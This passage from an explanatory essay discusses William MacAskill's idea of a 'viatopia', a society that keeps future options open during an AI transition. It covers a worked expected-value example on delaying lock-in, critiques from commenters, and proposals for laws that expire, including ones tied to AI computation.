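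MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what an ideal society would look like and try to build it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. Others deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough in the transition, because many huge problems will arrive together and people will need a way to choose between, for example, curing diseases sooner and slowing AI down.

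He suggests that a viatopia would have things useful to any society, whatever its aims, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. It would also keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. The "long reflection", which he and Ord have promoted in the past, is one version. In it, humanity would first make itself safe and then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future to build.

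A footnote in the EA Forum version of MacAskill's essay defines a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go from here. A society would just qualify if a coin toss decided between the best feasible outcome and a worthless one, and nobody could change the result. The definition therefore doesn't require keeping options open, which is MacAskill's best guess about how to reach a good future when we don't know which one is best.

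A variation on the earlier example shows when the guess is a good one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the two constitutions becomes permanent soon, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Otherwise, later people will choose, with an 80% chance of picking the better one. The campaigner can do one of two things:

- Promote the constitution she prefers, which raises its chance of being the permanent one, if lock-in happens, from 50% to 55%. With a 60% chance of being right, she adds 0.5 × 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.005 units of value.
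- Work to delay lock-in, which lowers its probability from 50% to 45%. This adds 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.015 units.

In an example with invented numbers, delaying lock-in does three times as much good as a person promoting her own choice. She would have to be 80% sure that her choice was better for the two to be equally good. This is why people who are very confident in their values have less reason to want a viatopia. The case for delay also depends on later people being fairly wise. If they would do no better than chance, delaying the choice would achieve nothing.

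In another comment on the essay, David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The example of the teenager gives part of an answer, because most people find it easier to agree that education is useful than to agree on an ideal life. This answer works well for wealth, peace and safety, but less well for organising debate so that better arguments win, because people would have to agree on which arguments are better, and Wei Dai doubts that they can.

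### Whether keeping options open is neutral

Keeping options open also shapes values. A society that tries to stop anyone from locking in a religion or ideology has decided that, for now, none is certain enough to make permanent. MacAskill's list for a viatopia includes institutions stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them, which would make the viatopia's own commitments some of the longest-lasting.

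So under the middle position, people in the transition should still influence the values of later generations, but they should influence fewer values, ones they have more reason to trust. A person who isn't sure how much AI systems matter morally can still be fairly sure that nobody should settle the question permanently next year. The fourth premise, that effort does more good in the transition than later, is also easier to defend when the effort goes into preserving options, because later actors can't preserve an option that is already gone, however much they know.

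Temporary rules are one way to do this. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, especially where we know least, as with the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

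An expiry date is harder to choose when the pace of change is uncertain. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, a law with a 20-year limit would come up for renewal after two centuries of change. MacAskill therefore suggests some laws could expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, instead of after a number of years. Someone would still have to make sure the law was reviewed when it expired, and by then the people with the power to cancel the review might be the ones who benefited most from the old rules.
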